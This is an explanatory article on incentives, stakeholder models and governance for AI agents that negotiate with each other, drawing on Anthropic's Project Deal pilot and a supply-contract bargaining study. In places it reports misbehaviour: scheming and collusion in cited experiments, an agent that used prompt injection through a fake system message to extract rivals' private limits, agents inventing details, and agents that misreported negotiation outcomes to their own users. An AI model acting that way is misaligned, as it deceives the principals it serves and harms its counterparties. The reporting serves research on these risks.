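# Incentive design, stakeholder modelling and governance for interacting AI agents in finance, negotiation and supply chains

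## Incentives, stakeholder models and governance when AI agents deal with each other

An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it plan, act through tools such as an ordering system or a payment account, and respond to the results. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In a multi-agent deployment, several agents work in the same environment and the outcome depends on their combined actions. Sometimes one owner runs them all, as when a company has one agent that processes new hires, another that opens their computer accounts and another that sets up their pay. In trade, the agents usually have different owners. A retailer's purchasing agent asks for a price and a supplier's sales agent quotes one, and neither has access to the other's instructions. Stakeholders are all those whose interests these dealings affect, whether or not an agent represents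 them, so they include the shoppers who eventually pay the retail price.

Testing an agent alone shows how it responds to inputs the tester chose. In a group, much of an agent's input comes from other agents, and some limits apply only to the group's total. *EAIR* (Gao, 2026), a framework for analysing such failures inside companies, gives the example of several customer-service agents that may each issue credit to customers. Each credit is within the agent's permission, but together the credits exceed the company's cap on compensation. Testing any single agent would not reveal the problem, because no single agent breaks a rule.

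Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." They describe how familiar weaknesses take different forms when agents interact. One agent's error becomes a premise for the next agent's work. Agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same input at the same time, and they often reinforce each other's mistakes where the designer hoped for an independent check. Adding a second agent to review the first may therefore improve safety less than it seems to.

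In February 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) stated that developers build and test AI systems in isolation, but that is less true now. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments on groups of the company's Claude agents. According to Anthropic, agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they meet as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. Agents in a market are roughly in the second situation.

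### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort failures in groups of agents by whether the agents share an objective and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share an objective but fail to reach it because their actions do not fit together. In one experiment, researchers gave one language model extra training on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. In 40 simulated scenes, the pair failed to clear a path 31 times, while models without the extra training failed twice. The experiment is small and the researchers designed it to produce a clash, but it isolates the problem well because either convention works when everybody follows it.

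Conflict, in their broad sense, is any outcome between agents with different objectives that could have been better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. If many people's assistants do this, restaurants appear fully booked when they are half empty.

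Collusion is cooperation between parties that the public relies on to compete. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Assad and colleagues (2020), cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. They inferred collusion from the margins, and the algorithms were far simpler than today's agents. But the study covers real stations and customers, unlike most evidence on this subject.

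Better models should help with miscoordination, since agents that communicate and predict each other well can settle on a convention. Conflict and collusion, however, arise from the agents' goals, so better models can't be expected to help and may make both worse.

### The principal-agent problem

Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, which is what goes wrong when one party (the principal) delegates to another (the agent). One cause is hidden information, which leads to adverse selection. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether it is a bad one and the buyer does not, so buyers offer an average price, and owners of good cars withdraw from the market. Another cause is hidden action, or moral hazard, which arises after the parties agree. For example, an employer cannot see how hard an employee works. Neither would matter much if both sides had the same goal, since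 the agent would have no reason to exploit what the principal cannot see. When their goals differ, the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the actual outcome is called agency loss.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, illustrate the standard remedy for unobserved effort with a gold mine. A good outcome is worth $2,000 to the owner and a bad one $500. Hard work raises the chance of a good outcome from one third to two thirds, but the owner sees only the gold. Under a flat wage, which the owner can set at zero in this simplified example, the worker gains nothing from effort and shirks. The owner then expects 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000. If the owner instead pays $100 for a good outcome and nothing for a bad one, effort raises the worker's expected pay from about $33 to about $67. If that difference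 is enough to compensate for the effort, the worker works hard, and the owner expects 2/3 × 1,900 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

They argue that systems in which a supervisor agent hands subtasks to other agents have the same structure, and that researchers should analyse them with the same tools. Each sub-agent receives material through its own prompt, tools and working memory that the supervisor does not automatically see. To see everything, the supervisor would have to process every retrieved document and every intermediate step, which would defeat the purpose of delegating. Reading a sub-agent's written reasoning only partly solves this, because the explanation a model writes need not match the computation behind its answer. They also argue that goals can diverge, citing experiments in which models concealed what they were doing while pursuing aims their operators had not set, which AI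 researchers call scheming. On this view, a model that schemes when it has private information, a diverging goal and some awareness of weak oversight is behaving just as the economic theory predicts.

Rauba and colleagues defend their theory's assumption that agents are rational maximisers as a deliberate simplification. They argue that it suits language models better than people because developers train models to optimise an objective. But this training does not guarantee that an agent will weigh a fine against a profit consistently, so whether a given agent responds to a given penalty must be tested. They respond more convincingly to the suggestion that technology will make sub-agents fully visible, arguing that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring cost nothing. The premise about agents' goals rests largely on scenarios that researchers constructed to create a conflict.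 These scenarios show that an agent can work against its owner, but not how often an ordinary purchasing agent will.

An owner who builds all the agents could instead give them one shared goal. Software need not have private ambitions as human team-mates do, and Hammond and colleagues accept that identical goals are easier to arrange for AI systems than for people. They add that agents with the same preferences and a working way to communicate can coordinate simply by having one announce a plan and the rest follow it, since none gains by lying or deviating. This holds when one principal controls every agent, the goal concerns the final outcome for the whole organisation, the agents can communicate in time, and their training and instructions have produced the intended goal. It fails when a company scores its sales agent on revenue and its warehouse agent on storage costs. Reid and colleagues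 list such mixed motives among the failures to expect even under unified control. In Gao's example of the credits, the problem can arise even when the agents' goals are aligned, because they lack a shared running total.

The proposal does not work between agents with separate owners, because a purchasing agent that shared the supplier's goal would be of no use to the buyer. Each principal has a principal-agent problem with its own agent, and the two agents have a bargaining problem with each other, in which each side has information it wants to conceal. Even a perfect solution to the principal-agent problem would not solve the bargaining problem.

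It may also be unclear who an agent's principal is. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) uses the term "shadow principals" for the model providers, platforms or advertisers whose interests an agent may serve while the user believes it works only for them. Most users neither build nor train their agents, so they have little way of noticing.

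### A bargain in numbers

Suppose a buyer values a machine part at 100 and the seller can supply it for 60. A sale creates a surplus, or total gain, of 40, which the price divides between them. At a price of 75, the buyer gains 25 and the seller gains 15. At 58, the buyer gains 42 and the seller loses 2. The total is still 40, so the two deals would score equally if judged only on surplus. But the deal at 58 violates individual rationality, the condition that a deal leaves no party worse off than refusing it would. Every price from 60 to 100 satisfies this condition.

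The value of refusing an offer depends on the alternatives. If another supplier offers the same part at 70, the buyer does worse by paying 75 than by refusing, even though 75 is well below 100. In *Adaptive Incentive Engineering in Citizen-Centric AI*, Koohy, Buermann and colleagues (2024) criticise individual rationality on this ground, as too simple a test for markets where users have other options or are locked in.

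Neither side knows the other's valuation, so an agent may gain by misreporting its own principal's. Suppose each agent reports a valuation and the price is set halfway between the two reports. If the buyer values a part at 100 and the seller values it at 60, honest reports give a price of 80 and a gain of 20 each. If the buyer's agent instead reports 70, the price falls to 65 and the buyer gains 35. But if the seller's agent also misreports and says 90, the buyer's report is below the seller's, so there is no sale and the whole surplus of 40 is lost. The rule lacks incentive compatibility, the property that following the rules is each participant's best choice.

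If a third party fixes the price at 75 and each side answers yes or no, neither can move the price, so neither gains by answering falsely. But a fixed price can prevent a worthwhile trade. If the buyer's valuation is 100 and the seller's is 80 instead of 60, a sale would still create a surplus of 20, but the seller will decline at 75. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when the two sides' possible valuations overlap and each side knows only its own, no rule can be incentive compatible, individually rational and bring about every worthwhile trade unless somebody adds money from outside. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that such failures come from strategic incentives, not a lack of ability, so more capable agents may not remove them.

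Koohy and colleagues observe that incentive compatibility achieves nothing in practice if participants do not understand it and misreport anyway in the hope of a better result. They have human users in mind, but an AI agent instructed to bargain hard might well do the same.

### What each lever can repair

The builders and owners of agents can change such outcomes by setting incentives, improving the agent's model of the party it serves, or enforcing rules from outside.

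Incentives work through the mechanism, the rules that turn participants' actions into outcomes and payments. Rauba and colleagues divide a mechanism into a decision rule, which determines what can happen, and a transfer rule, which assigns payments and penalties. Suppose the seller's agent is scored on the number of deals it closes. It will accept a price of 58, because its principal bears the loss of 2. Scoring the agent on profit removes its reason to accept. Incentives can thus align diverging goals if the agent responds to them and the designer can measure the right thing, but they don't correct an agent's factual errors.

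The same sale at 58 could also happen because the agent is using an outdated cost figure of 55. Even an agent with perfect incentives would then take the deal and record a profit of 3. Preventing this requires a better stakeholder model, which is the agent's explicit record of what a party wants, will accept and forbids. For the seller, it would include the true cost of 60 and perhaps the earliest date the factory can deliver. An accurate record lets an agent represent its principal faithfully, but two principals represented this way can still fail to agree. Two competing sellers with excellent records of their own interests can also raise prices together at their customers' expense. Accuracy also carries a risk in negotiation, since a buyer's agent that extracted the seller's true cost could offer 61 and refuse to go higher.

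A governance layer consists of software and agreements outside the agents that monitor them and enforce rules. The simplest part is a guardrail, a fixed check that blocks an action or sends it to a person for approval. A guardrail against sales below 60 stops the deal at 58 whether bad incentives or bad data led to it, as long as the guardrail doesn't take its limit from the same outdated record. A ledger that adds up all the credits would solve the problem of the compensation cap. Collusion is harder to catch because each price may be within its permitted range, and only the pattern across sellers shows it.

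Rules can stop agents from making a harmful deal but cannot help them find a good one, and someone must have the power to enforce them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* lists some tools for enforcement: agent identifiers, ways to track agents' behaviour, and ways to detect and respond to violations. A company can impose these on its own agents, but no single owner can impose them when agents from different companies interact. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) presents an Australian framework for this setting that maps selected risks and controls and identifies who can act on them.

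### Simulation, pilot and commercial use

How well these remedies work has to be tested, and the available tests can settle different questions. In a simulation, the agents trade in an artificial environment with invented stakes. Because the designers chose the 100 and the 60, they can calculate the surplus exactly and see how much of it the agents captured. They can also repeat the run hundreds of times with a single rule changed, which makes simulation the best method for showing cause and effect. Its weakness is that the results may not hold outside the simulation. Simulated fines take no real money from anyone, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns of test material that has leaked into a model's training data and of tasks that only loosely resemble real use.

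A pilot uses real people and real goods or money on a limited scale. It can show whether people can tell an agent what they want and whether they stand by the deals it makes. However, researchers can't observe participants' true valuations directly, so they have to estimate the surplus from what participants report. Participants are often few and friendly to the project. Organisers usually watch a pilot more closely than they will the finished system, and errors that staff catch by hand may not show up in the results. Reid and colleagues recommend moving through such stages gradually, increasing exposure to harm at each, and relying on agreement between several kinds of evidence rather than on any single test.

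Commercial use provides field evidence, because the counterparties pursue their own interests and are free to refuse, and the system has to keep working after the novelty has worn off. But the company that runs the system usually decides what to publish, and there is seldom a comparable group of deals made without the agent, so a fall in purchasing costs after an agent is introduced may only reflect falling market prices. Even a genuine saving may not increase the total surplus. When an agent lowers the price of the part from 75 to 65, the buyer gains 10, the seller loses 10, and the surplus remains 40.

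## Project Deal: agents briefed by interview trade for Anthropic staff

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long classified-ads market in its San Francisco office, in which AI agents did all the buying and selling of employees' belongings. The employees then met to hand over the items. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, is a pilot test of one way to build a stakeholder model, which is to brief each agent using only a short interview.

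### From interview to exchange

Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. After the experiment, it paid each person this amount as a gift card, plus what they had earned from sales and minus what they had spent. Before trading began, Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The interviews took less than ten minutes. The organisers then used the answers to write a custom system prompt for each person's agent, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

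The agents traded on Anthropic's Slack. A program picked agents at random, and each could use its turn to advertise an item, make an offer on someone else's or close a deal. The agents bargained in ordinary language, without a set protocol. They could not ask their principals questions, and nobody approved the deals. Anthropic notes that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

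The researchers ran four copies of the market at once, with the same people and goods. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In Runs B and C, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only the deals in Run A led to real exchanges, but participants did not learn this until they had answered a survey about all four runs. The researchers could then compare what the same person's item sold for under different models, which is impossible in an ordinary market because each item sells only once.

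In Run A, the agents closed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants said they were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. This is weak evidence of demand because the question was hypothetical and the company had given everyone $100 to take part.

### What the briefs recorded and missed

The interview and the prompt together made up the agent's stakeholder model. It contained the person's asking and minimum prices for the goods on sale, the things they wanted and what they would pay for them, and their preferred negotiating style. The interviewer had to cover more than seven items per person, which left little more than a minute for each, even before the wish list.

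One participant arrived at the exchange to find that their agent had bought a snowboard identical to one they already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately Claude had matched the person's preferences. But a snowboard is worth less to someone who already owns an identical one. An agent that has a record of its principal's tastes but not their possessions will count such a purchase as a gain. This is the same kind of error as selling a part at a loss because of an outdated cost figure.

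Agents sometimes made up details that were not in their briefs. One employee's agent offered a free day with her dog, and during the long discussion that followed, an agent apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The employee, her dog and the borrower did meet in the end, so the made-up excuse did no harm, but an invented delivery date in a supply contract could.

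The agents followed simple, specific instructions well. One employee allowed her agent to buy a single gift for itself for under $5, and it paid $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Another, Rowan, asked his agent to act like a luckless cowboy, and it did so throughout. It also announced, in an advertisement for a bicycle, that it had up to $100 to spend. This revealed little because everyone in this market had the same budget, but in most markets sellers would learn how high the buyer could go.

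### Opus against Haiku

Within Runs B and C, participants completed an average of 2.07 more deals when they had Opus than when they had Haiku (p = 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in a thousand such experiments). This is a large difference, since the 186 deals in Run A, each involving two people, come to between five and six per participant. An item was also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell with an Opus agent, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

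Opus agents also got better prices than Haiku agents. Using all 782 deals from the four runs and comparing similar items, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and got $65 after several bidders pushed the price up. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk the price down to $35.

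Models were assigned to people at random, but deals were not random, so Anthropic warns that its price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades. The raw average prices need even more caution. Opus agents sold to Haiku agents at a mean price of $24.18 and to other Opus agents at $18.63. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic attributes to the buyer's model after holding the item fixed, so much of it may come from differences in what those pairs traded.

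A better price for one party only shifts surplus from the other. Extra deals can create surplus, but in a market with both models, an Opus agent may win a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have made. The experiment therefore measures the advantage of having a better agent than other participants have, but does not show how much everyone would gain if they all upgraded.

Other researchers disagree about whether better models bargain better. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes large differences in negotiating skill among AI agents and suggests that users may need the best one. But *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared four leading models with human negotiators, found no improvement with better models. The results may differ because Project Deal compared Opus and Haiku, from opposite ends of one developer's line, while the leading models at any given time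 may be much closer in ability. Bargaining behaviour also differs between providers, which Project Deal could not show because all its agents were Claude models. The Opus and Haiku models it used have since been superseded, so the dollar figures are of historical interest, but differences between agents will still matter as long as some people use cheaper models than others.

### Why the losers did not notice

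After the runs, participants rated the fairness of individual deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was about a fifth of a point higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, but the difference was not significant. Participants also ranked the four bundles of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. In a group that small, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be significant by the usual test, so the rankings don't show whether people sensed a difference.

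An average fairness score near 4, the middle of the scale, is limited evidence that individual deals were fair. Deals that were unfair to buyers could offset deals that were unfair to sellers. People will also seldom see a difference of a few dollars as unfair when an item is used and has no obvious price. The owner of the folding bike has no reason to object to $38 unless they know that another agent could have got $65.

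Questions about individual deals also leave out the deals that never happened, which were the clearest loss for Haiku's users. A person whose agent failed to sell a lamp has no transaction to rate and may conclude that nobody wanted a lamp. The participants in Project Deal saw the results of all four runs before they answered. An ordinary customer would see only one, so the company would learn even less from a satisfaction survey about how well its agents represent people.

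An operator can do better with the data it already holds. If the brief contains a minimum price of $30 and an asking price of $70, a seller who gets $38 has captured a fifth of the range, and one who gets $65 has captured almost nine tenths. Anthropic used a similar measure to analyse aggressive sellers. The operator could identify weak agents without asking users how they felt by averaging this measure across each model's sales and tracking the share of items left unsold. This relies on the interview having recorded the right minimum. For a sample of cases, the operator could also have a second model negotiate in a simulated copy of the market, as Anthropic did on a larger scale.

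It is hard to judge from this group how often such a disadvantage would go unnoticed elsewhere. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the agents, trading cheap things with colleagues they would meet again, and Anthropic says it did not try to make the market especially competitive or adversarial. People would presumably check the sale of a car more carefully than the sale of a lamp, but they would also have more to lose and would be dealing with strangers.

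### Did the instructions matter?

Some participants wanted a gentle agent, including one who did not want to come across as a haggler to his coworkers. Another participant told his agent to negotiate hard and start with lowball offers. Anthropic had Claude identify from the interviews which participants had asked for an aggressive agent, then compared results. Sellers who had asked for one were not significantly more likely to sell. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and not significant. Buyers who had asked for an aggressive agent did not pay less.

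A much larger experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), reached a different conclusion. In a competition, 278 people from over 40 countries wrote prompts for agents, which then took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the main round, each agent bargained with every other over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers used a language model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (firmness in pressing one's own interests).

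Overall, warm agents claimed more value and left a better impression on the other side. In negotiations that ended in agreement, however, Vaccaro and colleagues found that warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones. Warm agents came out ahead overall because they reached agreement more often. Dominant agents claimed more in price negotiations but tended to provoke deadlock. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) gives the example of "The Art of the Deal", an agent prompted to use ruthless tactics. Its counterparts often walked away, so it claimed little. "Therapist 2.0", which was told to build rapport and then extract as much value as possible, did well on both counts.

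These are correlations, since people chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may also have written better prompts in other ways. But the agents' instructions clearly affected their results. The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its objectives, the importance of each issue and its walk-away points before every negotiation. Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its counterparts a fake system message that asked them to list their offers from opening to final and promised that Inject+Voss would not see the answers. This technique, called prompt injection, plants instructions in text that another model will read. It extracted private limits that the other agents were supposed to keep secret. Anthropic mentions the danger, but its friendly office market did not test for it.

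In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra studied how far differences between people persist when AI agents negotiate for them. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a $4,000 surplus to divide. Everyone had the same goal, because bonuses depended on the surplus their agents won, and everyone could test their prompts as often as they liked. If agents evened out human differences, results should have varied only because of randomness in the model.

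Outcomes varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly, and they depended on who had written the instructions. Imas and colleagues found that personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, while embeddings (numerical representations of text) explained 63%. Better models made little difference. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's own goal "machine fluency" and warns that it could become a new source of inequality.

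Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that its result is somewhat in tension with this. The pilot's small size is probably part of the explanation, since the competition had over 200 times as many negotiations and could detect much smaller effects. In the pilot, aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more (p = 0.778), which implies a 95% interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. The data therefore cannot rule out a saving of $3, which would be larger than the $2.45 that buyers gained from having Opus. Anthropic's remark that model quality mattered much more than instructions goes further than this evidence supports.

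The experiments also differed in who wrote the prompt. In the other two studies, participants wrote their own instructions, had a reward to aim for and could revise the instructions after trial runs. In Project Deal, everyone answered the same interviewer and the organisers turned the answers into prompts, which probably removed much of the difference between skilled and unskilled instructions. If so, interviewing may be a partial remedy for unequal machine fluency. A study could test this by having each participant both give an interview and write a prompt, then sending the two resulting agents into the same market.

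The setting may also have mattered. A Project Deal agent that found a seller too stubborn could look for something else to buy, and such competition limits what hard bargaining can achieve. The Toyota agents each had one counterparty and a $4,000 range to bargain over. Anthropic also reduced each interview to a yes or no on aggression, so a polite request for firmness counted the same as an order to lowball everyone.

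Asking price was one difference between principals that did show up in Project Deal's results. Sellers who named higher prices got more for what they sold. Some of them must have owned better things, so the $6 doesn't measure the effect of asking for more. Still, the result suggests that interview designers should worry more about getting the numbers right than about the agent's tone.

### What to put in the brief

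For each item, an agent needs to know the price at which its principal would walk away, which often differs from the price they hope for. It needs to know what the person already has and which purchases would replace each other, so that it doesn't buy two bicycles because both were cheap. It also needs a ranking of what the person wants, because someone with $100 and eight wishes can't have them all, and without priorities the agent will spend the money on whatever comes up first.

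Recent test environments show ways to write this down. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of agents negotiating over a car, marks each preference in the prompt as critical, important or flexible, and tells the agent to give way on flexible points to win critical ones. The prompt in *TERMS-Bench* (2026) forbids the buyer's agent to accept a price above its walk-away price or to reveal that limit. Since a model may still break a rule in its prompt, a guardrail outside the agent should check any deal against the same limit before it becomes binding, and signed authority to spend can let the other side check it too.

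Recording a limit and revealing it are separate decisions. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) start from Project Deal and test how much each agent should know about the other side. In simulated exchanges of goods, they gave each agent either the other side's ranking of the goods or the exact values. With exact values, the total gains of Claude Sonnet 5 agents rose from 72% to 86% of the maximum, but those of GPT-6 Sol agents fell from 98% to 91%.

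In a simulated auction with three buyers and three sellers, exact information did more damage. Agents that knew everyone's values and costs made more ambitious demands, so bids fell short of asking prices and worthwhile trades failed. For Claude Opus 5.5, gains fell from about 95% to 64% of the maximum. Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents this information directly, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would reveal in conversation, as Rowan's agent did. But it is a reason for every brief to list what the agent may disclose. Saying "I would prefer the blue one" can help both sides find a good trade, while saying "I can pay up to $100" mostly helps the seller.

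### When to ask the principal again

The agent would not have bought the second snowboard if it had asked one question first. There is still little research on how much authority to give agents. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares full delegation with AI advisors and coaches. It cites a review of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which involved structured delegation of decisions.

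Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested how consulting the user affects an agent's negotiating results. They ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In the basic version, the agent received a complete written description of its user's preferences. In another, it had to learn them by asking a user, played by a language model. The agent could consult this user before and during the negotiation, and the user had to approve the final deal. Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average than those given the written description. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in the opening conversation and afterwards gave a stock reply such as "I'll leave it to you". There was no gain when the user gave only stock replies from the start.

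An opening interview thus produced about half of the benefit, and answering questions later produced the rest. The comparison probably understates the value of asking in a case like the snowboard, because the written description in these games left nothing out. However, most of the gain came from games about a single price, where a better deal for one side is a worse deal for the other. Consultation brought no significant improvement in the two games where players divided several kinds of goods and could both benefit from a well-chosen trade. Only one side had a user to consult, so the advantage might shrink if both did.

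However, agents with a user presented a flexible wish to the other side as a fixed limit in 17% of negotiations, compared with 3% for agents without a user. One simulated user described a figure as a strong target and not a hard minimum, but the agent told the other side that it was non-negotiable. Labelling preferences in the brief is therefore not enough to ensure that the agent represents them faithfully. Pan and colleagues also found almost no relation between such bluffing and the payout.

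Agents also misled their own users. According to the language model that reviewed the transcripts, the agent misreported what had happened or left out an important alternative in about 13% of negotiations with a user. One agent urged its user to accept, claiming that the seller refused to lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate of misconduct towards users ranged from under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker of the two models in Project Deal.

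Approval protects a principal only if they know what they are approving. A marketplace that asks for confirmation should therefore show the item, the price and the other open offers directly from its own records, with any summary from the agent shown alongside. People who face constant requests tend to approve them without reading, so asking about every deal would not help when there are many. Each person in Project Deal made five or six deals, few enough to confirm one by one, but a purchasing department with thousands of orders would need to ask only in particular cases, such as when the price is close to the limit, the item is not in the brief, or the principal already owns it.

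## Supply contracts negotiated between language models and checked against theory

In Project Deal, Anthropic could see which agents got better prices, but not how good the deals could have been. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain over a simulated supply contract for which economists had already worked out how two fully rational parties would behave. Comparing the results with this theory let Liang and Xu measure how far the agents fell short of the best possible contract and how the two sides split the gains.

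### The contract

A retailer buys stock to resell at $60 a unit, and a manufacturer can make it for $30 a unit. They negotiate a quantity q and a total payment T. The retailer must order before it knows how many units customers will want, and leftover units are worthless. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The buyer knows which average applies, while the seller knows only that they are equally likely. Their profits are:

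- Buyer: 60 × E[min(D, q)] − T
- Seller: T − 30q

D is demand, and min(D, q) is the number of units sold, since the retailer can't sell more than it ordered or more than customers want. E is the average over all possible levels of demand.

The payment cancels out when the two profits are added, so the surplus depends only on the quantity. It is largest when the order equals average demand, and economists call this maximum the "first-best" surplus. A low-demand buyer who orders 40 units will sell about 36 on average, for $2,161. Making all 40 costs $1,200, which leaves a surplus of $961. With high demand and an order of 80, the surplus is $2,161.

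A buyer facing high demand has a reason to pretend that demand is low, because the seller may then settle for less. But to be convincing, the buyer has to place a small order and give up profitable sales.

The agents bargained by alternating offers. One proposed a quantity and a payment, with a short message, and the other either accepted the offer or rejected it and made the next one. If they had no deal after ten rounds, both got nothing.

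Each side also had a discount factor, the fraction of its profit that remains after each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a surplus of 100 is worth 90 if the parties agree in round two and 100 × 0.9² = 81 if they agree in round three. With a factor of 0.4, it is worth 16 in round three. A party with a high discount factor is patient, meaning it loses little by waiting.

### The equilibrium as a yardstick

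Patience gives a party bargaining power because it can afford to refuse a poor offer. Suppose first that both sides know everything, including average demand. A buyer making an offer must give the seller at least as much as the seller would get by refusing and making its own offer one round later, after the loss from delay. Ariel Rubinstein solved this problem in 1982. If there is no limit on the number of rounds, the side that proposes first gets a share of

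(1 − δ_other) / (1 − δ_own × δ_other),

where δ is the discount factor. If both factors are 0.9, this is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%. If the proposing buyer has a factor of 0.4 and the seller 0.9, the buyer gets 0.1/0.64, or about 16%. In both cases they agree immediately, because each can work out what refusing would bring.

Hidden demand makes the problem harder because each move may also reveal information. The standard solution is a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, where each party makes its best move given its beliefs and the other side's strategy, and updates those beliefs from the other's moves by the rules of probability. When the seller moves first, it offers a contract that only a high-demand buyer would want. A high-demand buyer accepts it. A low-demand buyer refuses, which reveals that its demand is low, and proposes a smaller order that the seller accepts in round two. When the buyer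 moves first, the size of its order reveals its demand and the seller accepts at once. Across these cases, the negotiation takes an average of 1.25 rounds.

In 2015, Feng, Lai and Lu published the solution for a seller who moves first, and Liang and Xu derived the buyer-first version themselves. For each condition, the equilibrium gives a number of rounds, a quantity and a division of the surplus to compare with what the agents did. Equilibrium play is the best response to an opponent who also follows the equilibrium, but an agent facing a weaker opponent may earn more by departing from it, so a departure is not always a mistake.

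### Agreement and delay

The study used a flagship, a mid-tier and an older baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Its 9,840 negotiations include many variations, but the main results come from 2,160 in which a model bargained with a copy of itself. Each model ran 15 of these negotiations for each of 16 combinations of buyer type, first proposer and patience.

| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of first-best surplus | Share after discounting | Loss-making contracts |
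|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% | 6.5% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

The agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the first-best surplus before discounting. The rules made agreement likely, since the buyer had no other supplier and any profitable contract was better than no contract. Most of the lost surplus was due to contracts for the wrong quantity, and about a quarter was due to failed negotiations.

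The agents negotiated for 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. This delay reduced the surplus by between 21% and 34% of the first-best level, depending on the discount factors. Flagship models took the longest. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max captured 98.7% of the surplus before discounting but 50.8% afterwards, less than any of the baseline models.

Sellers' opening offers were part of the cause. They averaged 60.5 units, about halfway between 40 and 80, which suited neither type of buyer. Buyers who moved first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, so their orders revealed their type. But these negotiations took just as long, because the agents kept haggling over the price.

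How much the delay matters depends on what the parties lose during each round in practice. Language models exchange offers in seconds, so Liang and Xu describe the discounted figures as a stress test rather than an estimate of money lost. The loss would be real if a manager took a day to approve each offer while the shop ran out of stock. Without discounting, the agents took even longer (4.02 rounds, against 3.39 when both sides had a discount factor of 0.9) and captured almost the same surplus.

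### Who gets the surplus

When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. These figures are hard to interpret because the same model played both sides. Qwen3-Max buyers took 91.4%, for example, which could reflect strong buying or weak selling. Liang and Xu therefore also matched the three companies' flagship models against each other, with 240 negotiations for each pairing of seller and buyer. The table gives the buyer's share in percent, including the matches between copies.

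| Seller | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 54.3 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 66.4 | 79.0 | 91.4 |

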